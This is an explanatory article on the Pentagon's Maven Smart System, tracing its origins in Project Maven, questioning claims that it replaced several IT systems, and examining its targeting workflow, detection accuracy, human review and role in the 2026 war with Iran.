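# The Maven Smart System and the Pentagon's move to one platform for military data

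## What the Maven Smart System is and what the Pentagon says it has replaced

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is software that US forces use to view military data and to plan and direct operations. Palantir, an American data-analytics company, builds it. Users work mainly from a digital map that combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly and enemy units. MSS grew out of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) began in 2017 to apply artificial intelligence to drone video. MSS drew wide attention in 2026, when US forces used it to plan strikes on thousands of targets in Iran.

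Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), said on 8 September 2026 that MSS had already replaced "six, eight, ten" IT systems that military personnel used to analyze data. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reported his remarks, which he made at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington. The aim was a "golden thread" of data running from sensors to the software that gathers and displays what they detect, and then to decisions and actions.

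Stanley also described work still under way. The Pentagon is trying to add data on units' readiness and location, supply chains and budgets, along with modeling and simulation, which let staff test a plan in software before choosing it. A military headquarters has separate directorates for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and other functions, each with its own data. MSS initially linked intelligence and operations. Stanley called extending it to the other directorates "horizontal integration". The war with Iran had shown a need for this, since planners lacked a good 90-day picture of their munitions.

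*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), the trade site ExecutiveGov's retelling of the Defense One report, described MSS as already supporting logistics, readiness and budgeting. Stanley was more modest two weeks later at the DefenseTalks conference, where he called the Pentagon "really good" at tactical uses of data but "not good" at tying in supply chains and logistics all the way back to procurement (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). By his account, most of the move into supplies was still to be done in late September.

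Defense One's headline uses the phrase "everything app," which does not appear in the article's quotations from Stanley. In consumer technology, the phrase means a single application, such as China's WeChat, in which people chat, pay, shop and book travel. It reasonably describes the ambition for MSS, but it greatly overstates what the evidence shows the software did in September 2026.

### From drone video to a command platform

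Much of the public history rests on one book, Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026). The program's budget is secret, and for years reporters have been unable to obtain its records through freedom-of-information requests. In his review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) found the book even-handed but said readers might wonder whether officials sometimes gave Manson a curated view.

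Project Maven began because drones sent back more video than analysts could watch, even in twelve-hour shifts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had overseen the project, described the problem to a Stanford University class in 2020, and Steve Blank, who co-taught the course, wrote up the talk. The project used computer vision, AI that finds and labels objects in images and video. Marine colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project until late 2021, won approval for it in April 2017, after a demonstration in which a model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object came into view.

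By the end of 2017 the team had given its software to special operations troops in Somalia, who found it useless and disconnected it. Kraus writes that the troops later got some use out of it with a contractor's help, and that during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of the software's detections were wrong. In 2018 the software reached over 60 sites.

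Google was among the first suppliers of these models. Its employees protested when they learned of the work in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its contract, which ran out in 2019. Maven's staff kept using Google's algorithms, maintained by another firm, until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work.

Google and Palantir did different jobs on Maven, though short histories tend to present Palantir as Google's successor. Google supplied models that recognize objects, and Palantir supplied software for viewing what the models found. One such history, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, correctly says that Palantir stepped in shortly after Google left. At first, troops had viewed Maven's detections inside whatever program they already used for drone footage. In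 2018 Cukor had several organizations, including Palantir and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, build a display for Maven itself. He knew Palantir's software from Afghanistan, where in 2011 it had combined scattered records and revealed that US forces had raided a single location at least 20 times. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became MSS, which was at first an additional system for troops to use.

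MSS grew beyond a display through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, tested it for targeting from 2020. In a March 2026 talk, transcribed in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, Stanley recalled an operations center that used whiteboards, static pictures and PowerPoint slides. The models could detect cars and people well enough, but people still processed the detections by hand. His team dropped its assumption that giving troops AI would be enough. "The real issue is workflow," he said. The team then aimed to carry a piece of information through a whole chain of decisions in one program, which is why the number of programs previously needed came to matter.

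After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used MSS to help it pass the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, 267 of them on the busiest day. The platform then spread through the US military. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told the DefenseTalks audience that the number had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. The Coast Guard seems to be the newest user. Kraus listed it among Maven's users in July, but Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, reported in late November that the service was still pursuing the system.

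Officials and journalists often confuse matters by using "Maven" for both the program and the software. Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, for instance, put "Project Maven" at the center of the strikes on Iran. CSIS uses "Maven" for the program and "MSS" for the platform. The program has several lines of work, including the models that recognize targets, and the platform shows those models' findings alongside much other information. Manson counted 179 data sources feeding the version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, in 2024.

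Sources disagree on whether Project Maven still exists. CSIS treats it as a current program, whereas DefenseScoop (2026), a news site on military technology, called it "now-defunct" in August. Both descriptions are defensible because the Pentagon split the project up in 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery, took the computer-vision models, and CDAO took the MSS licenses and the work on text. *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) indicates that the split did not go smoothly. The single team of about 45 people that Stanley remembers is gone, but its products are more widely used than ever. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* still describes a separate offshoot of Maven at NGA, alongside MSS.

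MSS is a bundle of software. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* lists Foundry, Gaia, Target Workbench, Maverick and LogX among the parts of MSS. Foundry is Palantir's general product for managing data, which the company also sells to businesses. Two offices may therefore share the "one platform" but work mostly in different parts of it.

### Why there were so many systems

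The US armed services recruit, train and equip forces, while 11 combatant commands generally direct them in war. Each command covers a region, as Central Command does, or a function such as transport. All 11 used MSS by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). They adopted it at different times, and Northern Command, which defends North America, was still switching to it in 2024, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*.

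Such a headquarters handles command and control, which means knowing where forces are, deciding what they should do, and ordering them to do it. A combatant commander does this with troops, ships and aircraft from several services, each of which has long bought its own software. Each service also has separate software for different tasks. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the Army's older systems each served a single function, such as artillery and missile fire, logistics or airspace management.

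Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explained to the same Stanford class that military applications were "snowflake" products, each built separately with its own screen, keyboard and data. They shared nothing that the next application could build on. A company that puts many applications on one shared foundation spends less on each new one, but the Pentagon's costs did not fall in this way. People had to connect the systems themselves, and Mulchandani described officers cobbling a plan together out of PowerPoint, Excel and whiteboards.

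Many sensors also produce data in their own formats, which added to the problem. According to CSIS, analysts before MSS sometimes worked from paper printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor estimated that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analyzing it. His estimate is a personal recollection, and he has good reason to view MSS favorably, but Mulchandani's description from 2020 is broadly consistent with it.

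In an earlier consolidation, the Army spent 25 months removing 86 aging hardware and software items from its units to make way for the Command Post Computing Environment, a common system for headquarters in the field, according to Defense Daily's *Army Has Completed Mission Command Software Consolidation Effort*. By 2026, the Army had put that system on its list of old software to leave behind.

The Pentagon's larger answer is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" means that several services take part, and "combined" means that allies do. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Since 2019, under various versions of the name, the Pentagon has aimed to link the sensors, weapons and commanders in all of them, so that, for example, a Navy ship could fire at something an Air Force drone had found. CJADC2 is a goal, not a single piece of software.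 CDAO begins its definition, which CSIS reproduces, by saying that it is "not a single system", and DefenseScoop calls it a "network of networks".

This does not fully fit the idea of one platform that replaces others, because in a network of networks the older systems stay and are made to exchange data. A common platform could be the interface to such a network, or it could take over the work of the systems underneath. Officials' statements about MSS sometimes suggest the first and sometimes the second. The Marine Corps notice describes MSS as a component of a wider information system toward which the services are converging. In budget documents for fiscal 2027, which DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May, officials wrote of moving from "fragmented deployments to Joint enterprise tooling". The "fragmented deployments" are joint command-and-control software the Pentagon has already fielded,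 but officials did not commit in that passage to shutting down any older systems.

CJADC2 doesn't provide a way to count what has been replaced either. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress toward them. It also found that the services were duplicating one another's work. Without an agreed inventory of what existed before, any figure for how much has been replaced is hard to check.

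### Tracing the number

Stanley had used a similar figure six months earlier, on 12 March 2026, at Palantir's AIPCon 9 conference. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes him contrasting "eight or nine systems" with "a single visualization tool". In the transcript he gives the number twice, first for the systems that decision-makers had to look at every day, and then for the systems through which staff moved a detection by hand until it became a strike. Both times he was talking about targeting, since he was demonstrating how an MSS user goes from a detection to an attack without leaving the program.

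In September, Defense One gave a wider range of "six, eight, ten" systems and described them more loosely, as systems for analyzing data, without mentioning targeting.

Most likely this is the same estimate in a rougher form. The range includes eight and nine, and a speaker who gives three numbers in a row is probably not reading from an inventory. If so, the September figure covers only targeting software, not software for logistics or budgets. Stanley may have had other systems in mind by then, since MSS had added many thousands of users during the year, but in that case the count should have gone up, and its lower end went down. The spread might also reflect real differences between headquarters, with one using six programs and another ten. There would then be no single list, and the total across the Pentagon could be larger than ten.

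The word "replaced" may be the reporter's, because Defense One's sentence puts only the three numbers in quotation marks. In the transcript of his March remarks, Stanley said "instead of having" and "fuse", and described work that his colleagues used to do in eight or nine systems. He did not say in those remarks that anyone had turned the systems off.

No official list of the systems the Pentagon says MSS has replaced appears to be public, and Defense One, CSIS and Edwards name none. One possible candidate is the Global Command and Control System–Joint, but there is no public evidence that MSS has replaced it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says the older system gives joint commanders a fused picture of the battlespace, with tracks on a map and intelligence and imagery attached, which is close to what MSS offers.

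The Pentagon's claims about MSS have also become harder to check. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's new website listed only two of its officials, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was directing the MSS program.

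### Three meanings of "replaced"

Whether Stanley's statement is true depends on what "replaced" means. The word could describe at least three situations, which differ in what they save, what evidence would prove them, and how far they commit the Pentagon to Palantir.

An old system may now have a *connection* to MSS, meaning that its data appears there. The old system keeps running, and somebody keeps paying for it, because MSS needs it as a source. Analysts save time because they no longer have to open the old program and copy things out of it, and they save a lot if Cukor's 97 percent is anywhere near right. But the Pentagon spends more, since it now pays for both systems. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) closely fits this meaning when it says that MSS "aggregates data" from the command-and-control software of the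 services and the joint headquarters. Much of Stanley's March talk fits it too. He called MSS an "abstraction layer" and said that it had taken seven years to make the data connections and link the systems together. An abstraction layer is software that hides the complexity of other software beneath it, so it only works while that other software is still there.

*Migration* is a stronger claim. It means that the people who used the old system have moved to MSS and do their daily work there. In June 2026 an Army team went to Puerto Rico to help the 166th Regional Support Group and another headquarters move from the Command Post Computing Environment to MSS, according to DVIDS's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). This is a rare case in which both the old system and the units leaving it are named. Evidence of migration has to come from the old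 system, either from falling log-ins or from units that no longer train on it. The 100,000 users of MSS are not enough evidence, because a person can have an account on the new system and keep working in the old one.

An old system disappears only with *retirement*, when the Pentagon switches it off and ends its funding. That should leave a record, such as a shutdown date or a budget line that falls to zero. ExecutiveGov's *Army Unveils Data-Centric Transformation Plan for Future Warfare* reports that the Army has set a retirement target for another program, Next Generation Command and Control, which seeks to retire 13 older systems. Stanley's remarks in March and September include no such target or shutdown date for the systems MSS is meant to replace. Savings on the old software would come from retiring it, but retirement also removes a fallback. A headquarters whose older systems still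 run can return to them if MSS fails or if the Pentagon falls out with Palantir, provided that its staff still remember how to use them.

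## Targeting: from a detection to a strike

Targeting was the first job of MSS, and the public record covers it better than any other use. It includes everything from noticing something to judging whether an attack on it worked. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) explains that a headquarters has to find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those it may not lawfully attack, prioritize the rest, assign them to units and fire. An admiral at Central Command has since described much wider uses of MSS, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Central Command Operations Official Outlines Expansive Uses Of Maven Smart System*. But Stanley's "eight or nine systems" were for targeting, so targeting is the best place to look for what MSS has replaced.

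### Many feeds, one map

Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include satellite pictures and video, radar and infrared observations that get past cloud, and locations taken from mobile phones and social media posts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from early 2024. The data cannot be combined as they arrive, because drone video is a series of pictures, a radar track is a list of positions and speeds, and an intelligence report may be a paragraph that mentions a village.

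MSS deals with this by translating every source into a common set of objects. Software engineers call such a scheme an ontology, and Stanley named "the right data ontology" among the things that made the platform work. An object might be a vehicle, a unit or a building. It has properties, such as its position and the time of the last sighting, and links to other objects. For example, a radar may pick up something moving along a road, and a drone may film a truck there a minute later. Once an analyst or a matching rule decides that both records concern the same truck, the map can show one truck with two pieces of evidence behind it. Every later step then refers to the truck rather than to a video or radar file.

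Part of the saving comes from needing fewer connections. Feeding 179 sources directly into nine separate tools could take as many as 179 × 9 = 1,611 connections. With a shared set of objects in the middle, engineers need one for each source and one for each tool, or 188 in total. Nobody had built anything like 1,611 connections before MSS, so staff filled the gaps by copying information from one screen to another.

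The same arrangement makes it easier to add sources the designers never planned for. Probasco reports that other services and combatant commands joined one of the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises in October 2021 and connected their own software and hardware to the platform, and that the Space Force did so in February 2023. MSS also limits what each user sees according to role and security clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise.

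Al-Monitor (2026) quotes Aalok Mehta, director of the AI center at CSIS, calling MSS "essentially an overlay". Errors in the underlying systems therefore carry over into it. Katrina Manson describes an older example of such an error in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview about her book. In Afghanistan in 2001, the battery died in a device that US troops were using to call in a strike. When the device came back on, it had reset the coordinates to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. MSS did not exist then, but a shared map would display a wrong coordinate like that the same way as a correct one.

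### How the software marks a possible target

A computer-vision model learns from pictures that people have labeled. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 of them, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. The trained model draws a box around each thing it recognizes in a new image and adds a label such as "vehicle". The early Maven models assessed each frame of a video separately, so a box disappeared whenever the model missed the object in one frame. Manson told Hendrix that this flickering distracted the analysts in Somalia. The shape of the mark also mattered, because a solid blob over a person could hide whatever he was carrying on his shoulder.

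On the MSS map, yellow outlines mark potential targets. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that US forces may not strike, such as schools and hospitals. A yellow outline means only that the model has recognized a kind of object. It doesn't show whether a truck belongs to an army or a farmer. That information has to come from other sources or from a person.

Several companies have supplied the models. ECS, the contractor that brought many of those companies into the program, stresses in *How AI Innovation Transformed the Battlefield* (2025) that Maven's detections flow into whatever downstream system a unit uses. In the first combat trials, the Maven team paired its algorithm with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. MSS is therefore one of several destinations for the detections, and its spread does not by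 itself retire the older viewers.

### One target in the March 2026 demonstration

At Palantir's conference in March 2026, Stanley demonstrated the whole chain from detection to strike in about two minutes, using a made-up target. The demonstration is one of the most detailed public views of the software at work. Flecto has posted a transcript with stills of the screens, though the captions are its own interpretation. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, a former senior defense official dismissed the demonstration as an "extended Palantir commercial" and complained that it left viewers thinking AI was running the war with Iran.

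The stills begin with a satellite map of Woody Island in the South China Sea, with rings showing the range of the threats there. The next still shows drone video with red boxes that the computer-vision model has drawn around vehicles. At this point the software scans the video, while a person chooses which layers of data to display and which box deserves attention. This mostly replaces labor, since analysts used to stare at such video for up to 16 hours a day, by Stanley's account. They also watched it in a separate program from the map.

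Next, according to CSIS, analysts are still responsible for checking that the label correctly describes what is in the box. MSS helps by giving them other evidence about the same spot in one place, whereas analysts used to compare printouts from separate terminals. The stills show no separate screen for this check. In them, the user right-clicks on the vehicle and picks "Nominate to board" from a menu, which both accepts the label and proposes the vehicle as a target. A real headquarters may well require more steps between the two.

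Nominating a detection turns it into a card on a target board that the whole chain of command can see. Stanley described this as "left click, right click, left click". The board replaces the old whiteboards and slides, and it saves staff from moving each detection between systems by hand. Two of its seven columns hold new targets, one for "deliberate" targets that planners have chosen in advance and one for "dynamic" targets that turn up or move during the fighting. A card then moves through the other five columns: waiting for a weapon, paired with a weapon, in execution, waiting for a damage assessment, and complete.

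Stanley says each column involves a different decision. No column is labeled for legal review or for estimating harm to civilians, although Probasco lists filtering for lawful targets among the tasks practiced in the exercises. That work may happen before a card leaves the first two columns. It may also happen in another program, in which case Stanley's claim that users can go from identifying a target to attacking it "all from one system" needs qualification.

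Once a target is ready to be matched with a weapon, a tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender ranks the units that could attack it, based on time to target, distance, fuel, munitions and "AGM match". AGM probably stands for attack guidance matrix, a commander's table of which targets to attack, when and with what. Users can adjust how much each criterion counts, and the ranking updates as the situation changes.

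Stanley did not reveal the formula, but a weighted sum is a common way to do this. Suppose that only time and munitions matter. A nearby armored vehicle scores 0.9 for time and 0.4 for munitions, and a jet farther off scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the commander gives time a weight of 0.7 and munitions 0.3, the vehicle ranks first, by 0.75 to 0.62. If the commander swaps the weights, the jet ranks first, by 0.78 to 0.55. Whoever sets the weights therefore makes much of the decision before any target appears. Harm to civilians is not listed among the five criteria, though the attack guidance may include limits on it.

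The top match in the demonstration was STRYKER1, presumably a Stryker armored vehicle, with a heavy machine gun, 750 rounds and a time to target of 4 minutes and 23 seconds. A person then accepts this match or picks another. Without MSS, somebody has to find out where each unit is and what it carries, and Probasco describes matching munitions to targets as manual work with plenty of room for error.

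The user then orders the strike from the same screen. The demonstration shows less of how the order reaches the weapon than of any other step. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan's report for the defense publisher Janes, fills in some of this from conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. One representative's example was a message sent over Link 16, a radio data network that US and allied forces share, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot would only have to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. The aircraft's computer and Link 16 remain in use, and the message presumably replaces a voice call or coordinates that somebody would have to retype. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved a target and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Palantir's UK defense lead said it is up to each military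 to decide how far to automate, within legal bounds.

The last step is to review the result. Users can watch the effects of a strike through the same feeds they used to find the target, and MSS stores the assessment, which saves another transfer by hand. The final panel lists the target as destroyed, with no collateral damage, and puts "greater than 95 percent" beside each entry. That figure appears to be a confidence level, not the share of the vehicle destroyed. Stanley does not explain who or what filled in the entries, and the answer is not in the captions. The source matters because a camera that could not show who was inside a vehicle before the strike may not show it afterwards either.

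Stanley said that the sequence "literally took hours" when the work began and that his team had since cut the time significantly, but he gave no new figure. DefenseScoop reported that the time fell from hours to "minutes or less". The 4 minutes and 23 seconds on the screen is how long one vehicle would need to engage one target, excluding the time people spend deciding.

Flecto's commentary lists eight things that the demonstration combines, from map intelligence and video analysis to execution and damage assessment. That number fits the claim of eight or nine replaced systems, but the list is the site's own and gives functions rather than named programs. The demonstration does show that a user can get through the chain without retyping anything. Staff who work this way have moved to MSS for the middle of the chain, which covers the board, the ranking and the choice of weapon. At either end,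 MSS connects to sensors and weapons that keep their own software.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps developed this workflow in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which progress from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets. In 2020 a rocket destroyed a tank on the corps's training ground, the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Contractors revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them the system and hear their complaints.

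The best-known figure for the staff MSS saves comes from these exercises. By Probasco's account, the corps used MSS with roughly 20 people to match the performance of a US targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had the benefit of more than 2,000. The earlier cell handled time-critical targets, those that may move or act before an ordinary planning cycle can deal with them, and many consider it the most efficient targeting cell in US military history. CSIS quotes the comparison from Probasco's brief and calls it the "most striking publicly available measure" of the gains.

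CSIS describes this as an assessment of the system's impact in the 2023 and 2024 exercises, which makes it sound more like a measurement than it was. Probasco set out to explain how the Army and its contractors built MSS, and she writes that the system's details and application are not her focus. Her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise, in June 2023. The comparison with Iraq takes up two sentences and has no footnote.

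The brief also does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets per hour, the time from detection to firing, or the share of attacks that hit the right target. Probasco gives no error rate for either cell. The company MORSE continuously tested the software during development, but she does not report the results.

The two cells also worked in different conditions, since the Iraq cell was fighting a war and the corps's cell was firing at practice targets. Over the two decades between them, the armed forces gained more satellites, faster networks and cloud computing, all of which would have helped a targeting cell with or without MSS. The head counts may not be comparable either. The 20 are the people in the corps's cell and presumably exclude the contractors' engineers who worked beside them, while the 2,000 are "staff members" from whom the Iraq cell "benefitted", perhaps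 including many who worked elsewhere.

The researchers were also close to their subject. They worked under an agreement between CSET, the corps and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which had built an early display for Maven. The corps supplied data and access to its training, and Probasco thanks Cukor and Stanley, among others, for their insights. Outsiders could hardly have studied a system in secret use without such help. But the people who judged that the two cells performed equally well had probably built or used MSS.

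A fair test would give two cells of the same size the same feeds and targets, let only one of them use MSS, and count mistakes as well as speed. The claimed gain is so large that it would matter even if it were greatly overstated. If the corps had really needed 200 people to equal the Iraq cell, that would still be a tenfold reduction in staff. A large reduction is plausible, but the ratio of one to a hundred is not reliable.

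A second figure has a similar weakness. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book (2026), cites an NGA official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and who credited language models with a further fivefold increase. The figures do not separate targets that staff find during the fighting from those on a list drawn up beforehand, and finding new ones is much harder. They also measure only how many targets US forces can hit and do not show whether those were the right ones.

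### How accurate the detections are

Most of the published percentages for Maven's computer vision are several years old, and they do not all measure the same thing. Trajectory Magazine reported that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into its first combat trials, which began in the Middle East in December 2017. But Kraus writes that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. The gap may be partly due to differences in location, cameras and choice of measure.

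Suppose a scene contains 100 vehicles and a model draws 150 boxes, 60 of which contain a vehicle. The model has found 60 percent of the vehicles, but 90 of its 150 boxes, also 60 percent, are wrong. A supporter could cite the first figure and a critic the second, and both would be correct. The two kinds of error affect a targeting cell differently, because a missed vehicle may escape, while a person must reject each false box.

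The only published comparison of Maven with human analysts dates from early 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. The summary does not describe the test images or give the time analysts had to look at them. It notes that the training data came disproportionately from deserts and that the success rate was lower elsewhere.

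Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where they had to pick out people against thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*. In Ukraine in 2022, the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Failing to recognize a wrecked tank could mean wasting a missile on it. At sea, spray on a drone boat's lens sometimes made the algorithm lose the ship it was following, Manson told Hendrix.

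Developers could often repair such faults quickly. Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that when the models failed in Ukraine, the American team gathered more satellite images and had companies such as Microsoft and Amazon retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv. In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. But retraining requires examples from the new place, which can't be collected until there is something to photograph. So the models are likely to be weakest in the first days of a war somewhere unfamiliar, when commanders may want them most.

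These numbers are all out of date. Developers have retrained the models many times, and computer vision has advanced a great deal. Accounts from 2026 describe the current state without figures, and they disagree. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from a policy group that wants faster adoption of AI, treats computer vision as technically mature and blames institutions for still relying mostly on people to analyze imagery. CSIS writes that MSS has by all accounts improved dramatically since Probasco's brief, though this claim covers the whole platform and not only its detections. Manson still calls AI a "narrow, faulty tool". Both SCSP and Manson could be right, since the older figures show the technology working well in general but failing in particular places.

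### Human review at speed

CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on people's ability to direct the system and validate the models' labels. That ability is a reason to expect good decisions, but it doesn't show that the decisions are good, and CSIS cites no comparison of decisions made with and without MSS.

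Critics fear that operators will validate the system's output by reflex. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over their own judgment or other evidence. Kraus recounts from Manson's book how one officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) reports that operators increasingly click "accept" without seeing what the machine has found or why.

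Army leaders hoped that MSS would let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone, Probasco writes. In a cell of 20 people, that would allow 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If three people had to look at every target in turn, each would have 24 seconds. Some decisions are easy, but a headquarters working at that pace could not examine every image closely.

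MSS has also reduced people's formal role in targeting. Its developers told Manson that their decision loop had six points at which a person was involved. With MSS, computers take over at three of them, and a person only supervises at a fourth. The commander still makes the final decision to strike. Manson told Hendrix that she did this reporting in 2023 and 2024, so the count may have changed.

The usual reply is that people check every label, and some evidence supports this. Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy drop, which people who simply defer to a machine would not do. Analysts without AI also make mistakes. They miss things when tired, and the corps's own analysts were wrong about 16 percent of the time in the 2024 figures. If Cukor is roughly right that gathering data once took nearly all of an analyst's time, MSS could give analysts more time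 to think about each target. Some people also told Manson that the system could make commanders more accountable. It tags each piece of data, so an investigator can trace what a decision was based on.

In 2021 a US drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed putting AI on drone camera feeds. Nobody can test that claim, but software may sometimes notice a child or a water container that a tired analyst misses.

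These replies are reasonable, but they depend on whether commanders use the time they save for closer checks or for more targets. The 2024 figures give a rough idea of the difference. Reviewers who look at every image afresh should match the analysts' accuracy of about 84 percent, or exceed it, since the model may detect things they would have missed. Reviewers who accept everything will be right only as often as the model, 60 percent of the time.

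Checking labels also leaves out the hardest part of the decision, because a correct label can still lead to the death of the wrong person. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, describes such a case. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's algorithm detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said his friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

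This happened before the 18th Airborne Corps began testing MSS for targeting, so it is evidence about Maven's computer vision and not about the platform. If Barakat's account is true, the model correctly identified a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it. Checking the model's label would not have caught that mistake.

Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven was introduced there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes in its summary of the investigation that changes in US policy contributed to the increase. US forces carried out more strikes in those years, which can kill more civilians whatever software helps to choose them. The record from Somalia therefore neither supports the promise that AI would make strikes safer nor shows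 that AI made them more dangerous.

US military leaders often respond to such cases by saying that there will always be a human in the loop. Pentagon policy is looser, calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson takes to mean something closer to supervision. She argues in Bateman and Manson that the public needs to know how long people have for each decision, and whether they doubt the machine or themselves first. The Pentagon could test this by inserting images with known errors among the detections that reviewers see in exercises, counting how many they reject, and comparing that with how long they looked.

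## The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command directed the American air and missile campaign, Operation Epic Fury. No earlier operation on the public record used MSS on this scale. On the busiest day in Ukraine in 2022, there were 267 possible targets, and the Ukrainians did the shooting.

Klare reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, writes that military AI is mostly designed to help with unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites, such as a naval base, usually come from a list that Central Command has built up over decades and that military lawyers review. In Iran, MSS therefore had to organize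 a large stock of old targets as well as help staff find new ones. The published totals do not separate old targets from new ones.

### Counting the strikes

CSIS reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley said at the DefenseTalks conference in September that MSS had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, as Harper reported. By these figures, US forces struck an average of about 342 targets a day. Excluding the first day, they struck about 12,000 targets in 37 days, or about 324 a day, so the first day's total was roughly three times the daily average afterwards.

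O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, an analysis for Newsweek, puts the total at 13,000 after one month, which would raise the average to about 430 a day. Both dates can be right only if the strikes nearly stopped in the final week, so one of them is probably approximate. O'Connor also attributes the first day's strikes to a joint US-Israeli attack, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whereas CSIS attributes them to the United States alone.

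Neither Stanley nor CSIS defines "target", which could mean a whole base or a single building on it. Both credit MSS with helping, but they don't say how many targets staff handled in the software.

### Ten times what?

CSIS calls the first day "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era," but doesn't name an earlier campaign or give a figure for that era. A tenfold increase implies a baseline of about 100 targets a day, which matches the NGA official's estimate, in Manson's book, of what the US could hit before computer vision. The comparison probably comes from that estimate, since CSIS cites the same official elsewhere in its explainer.

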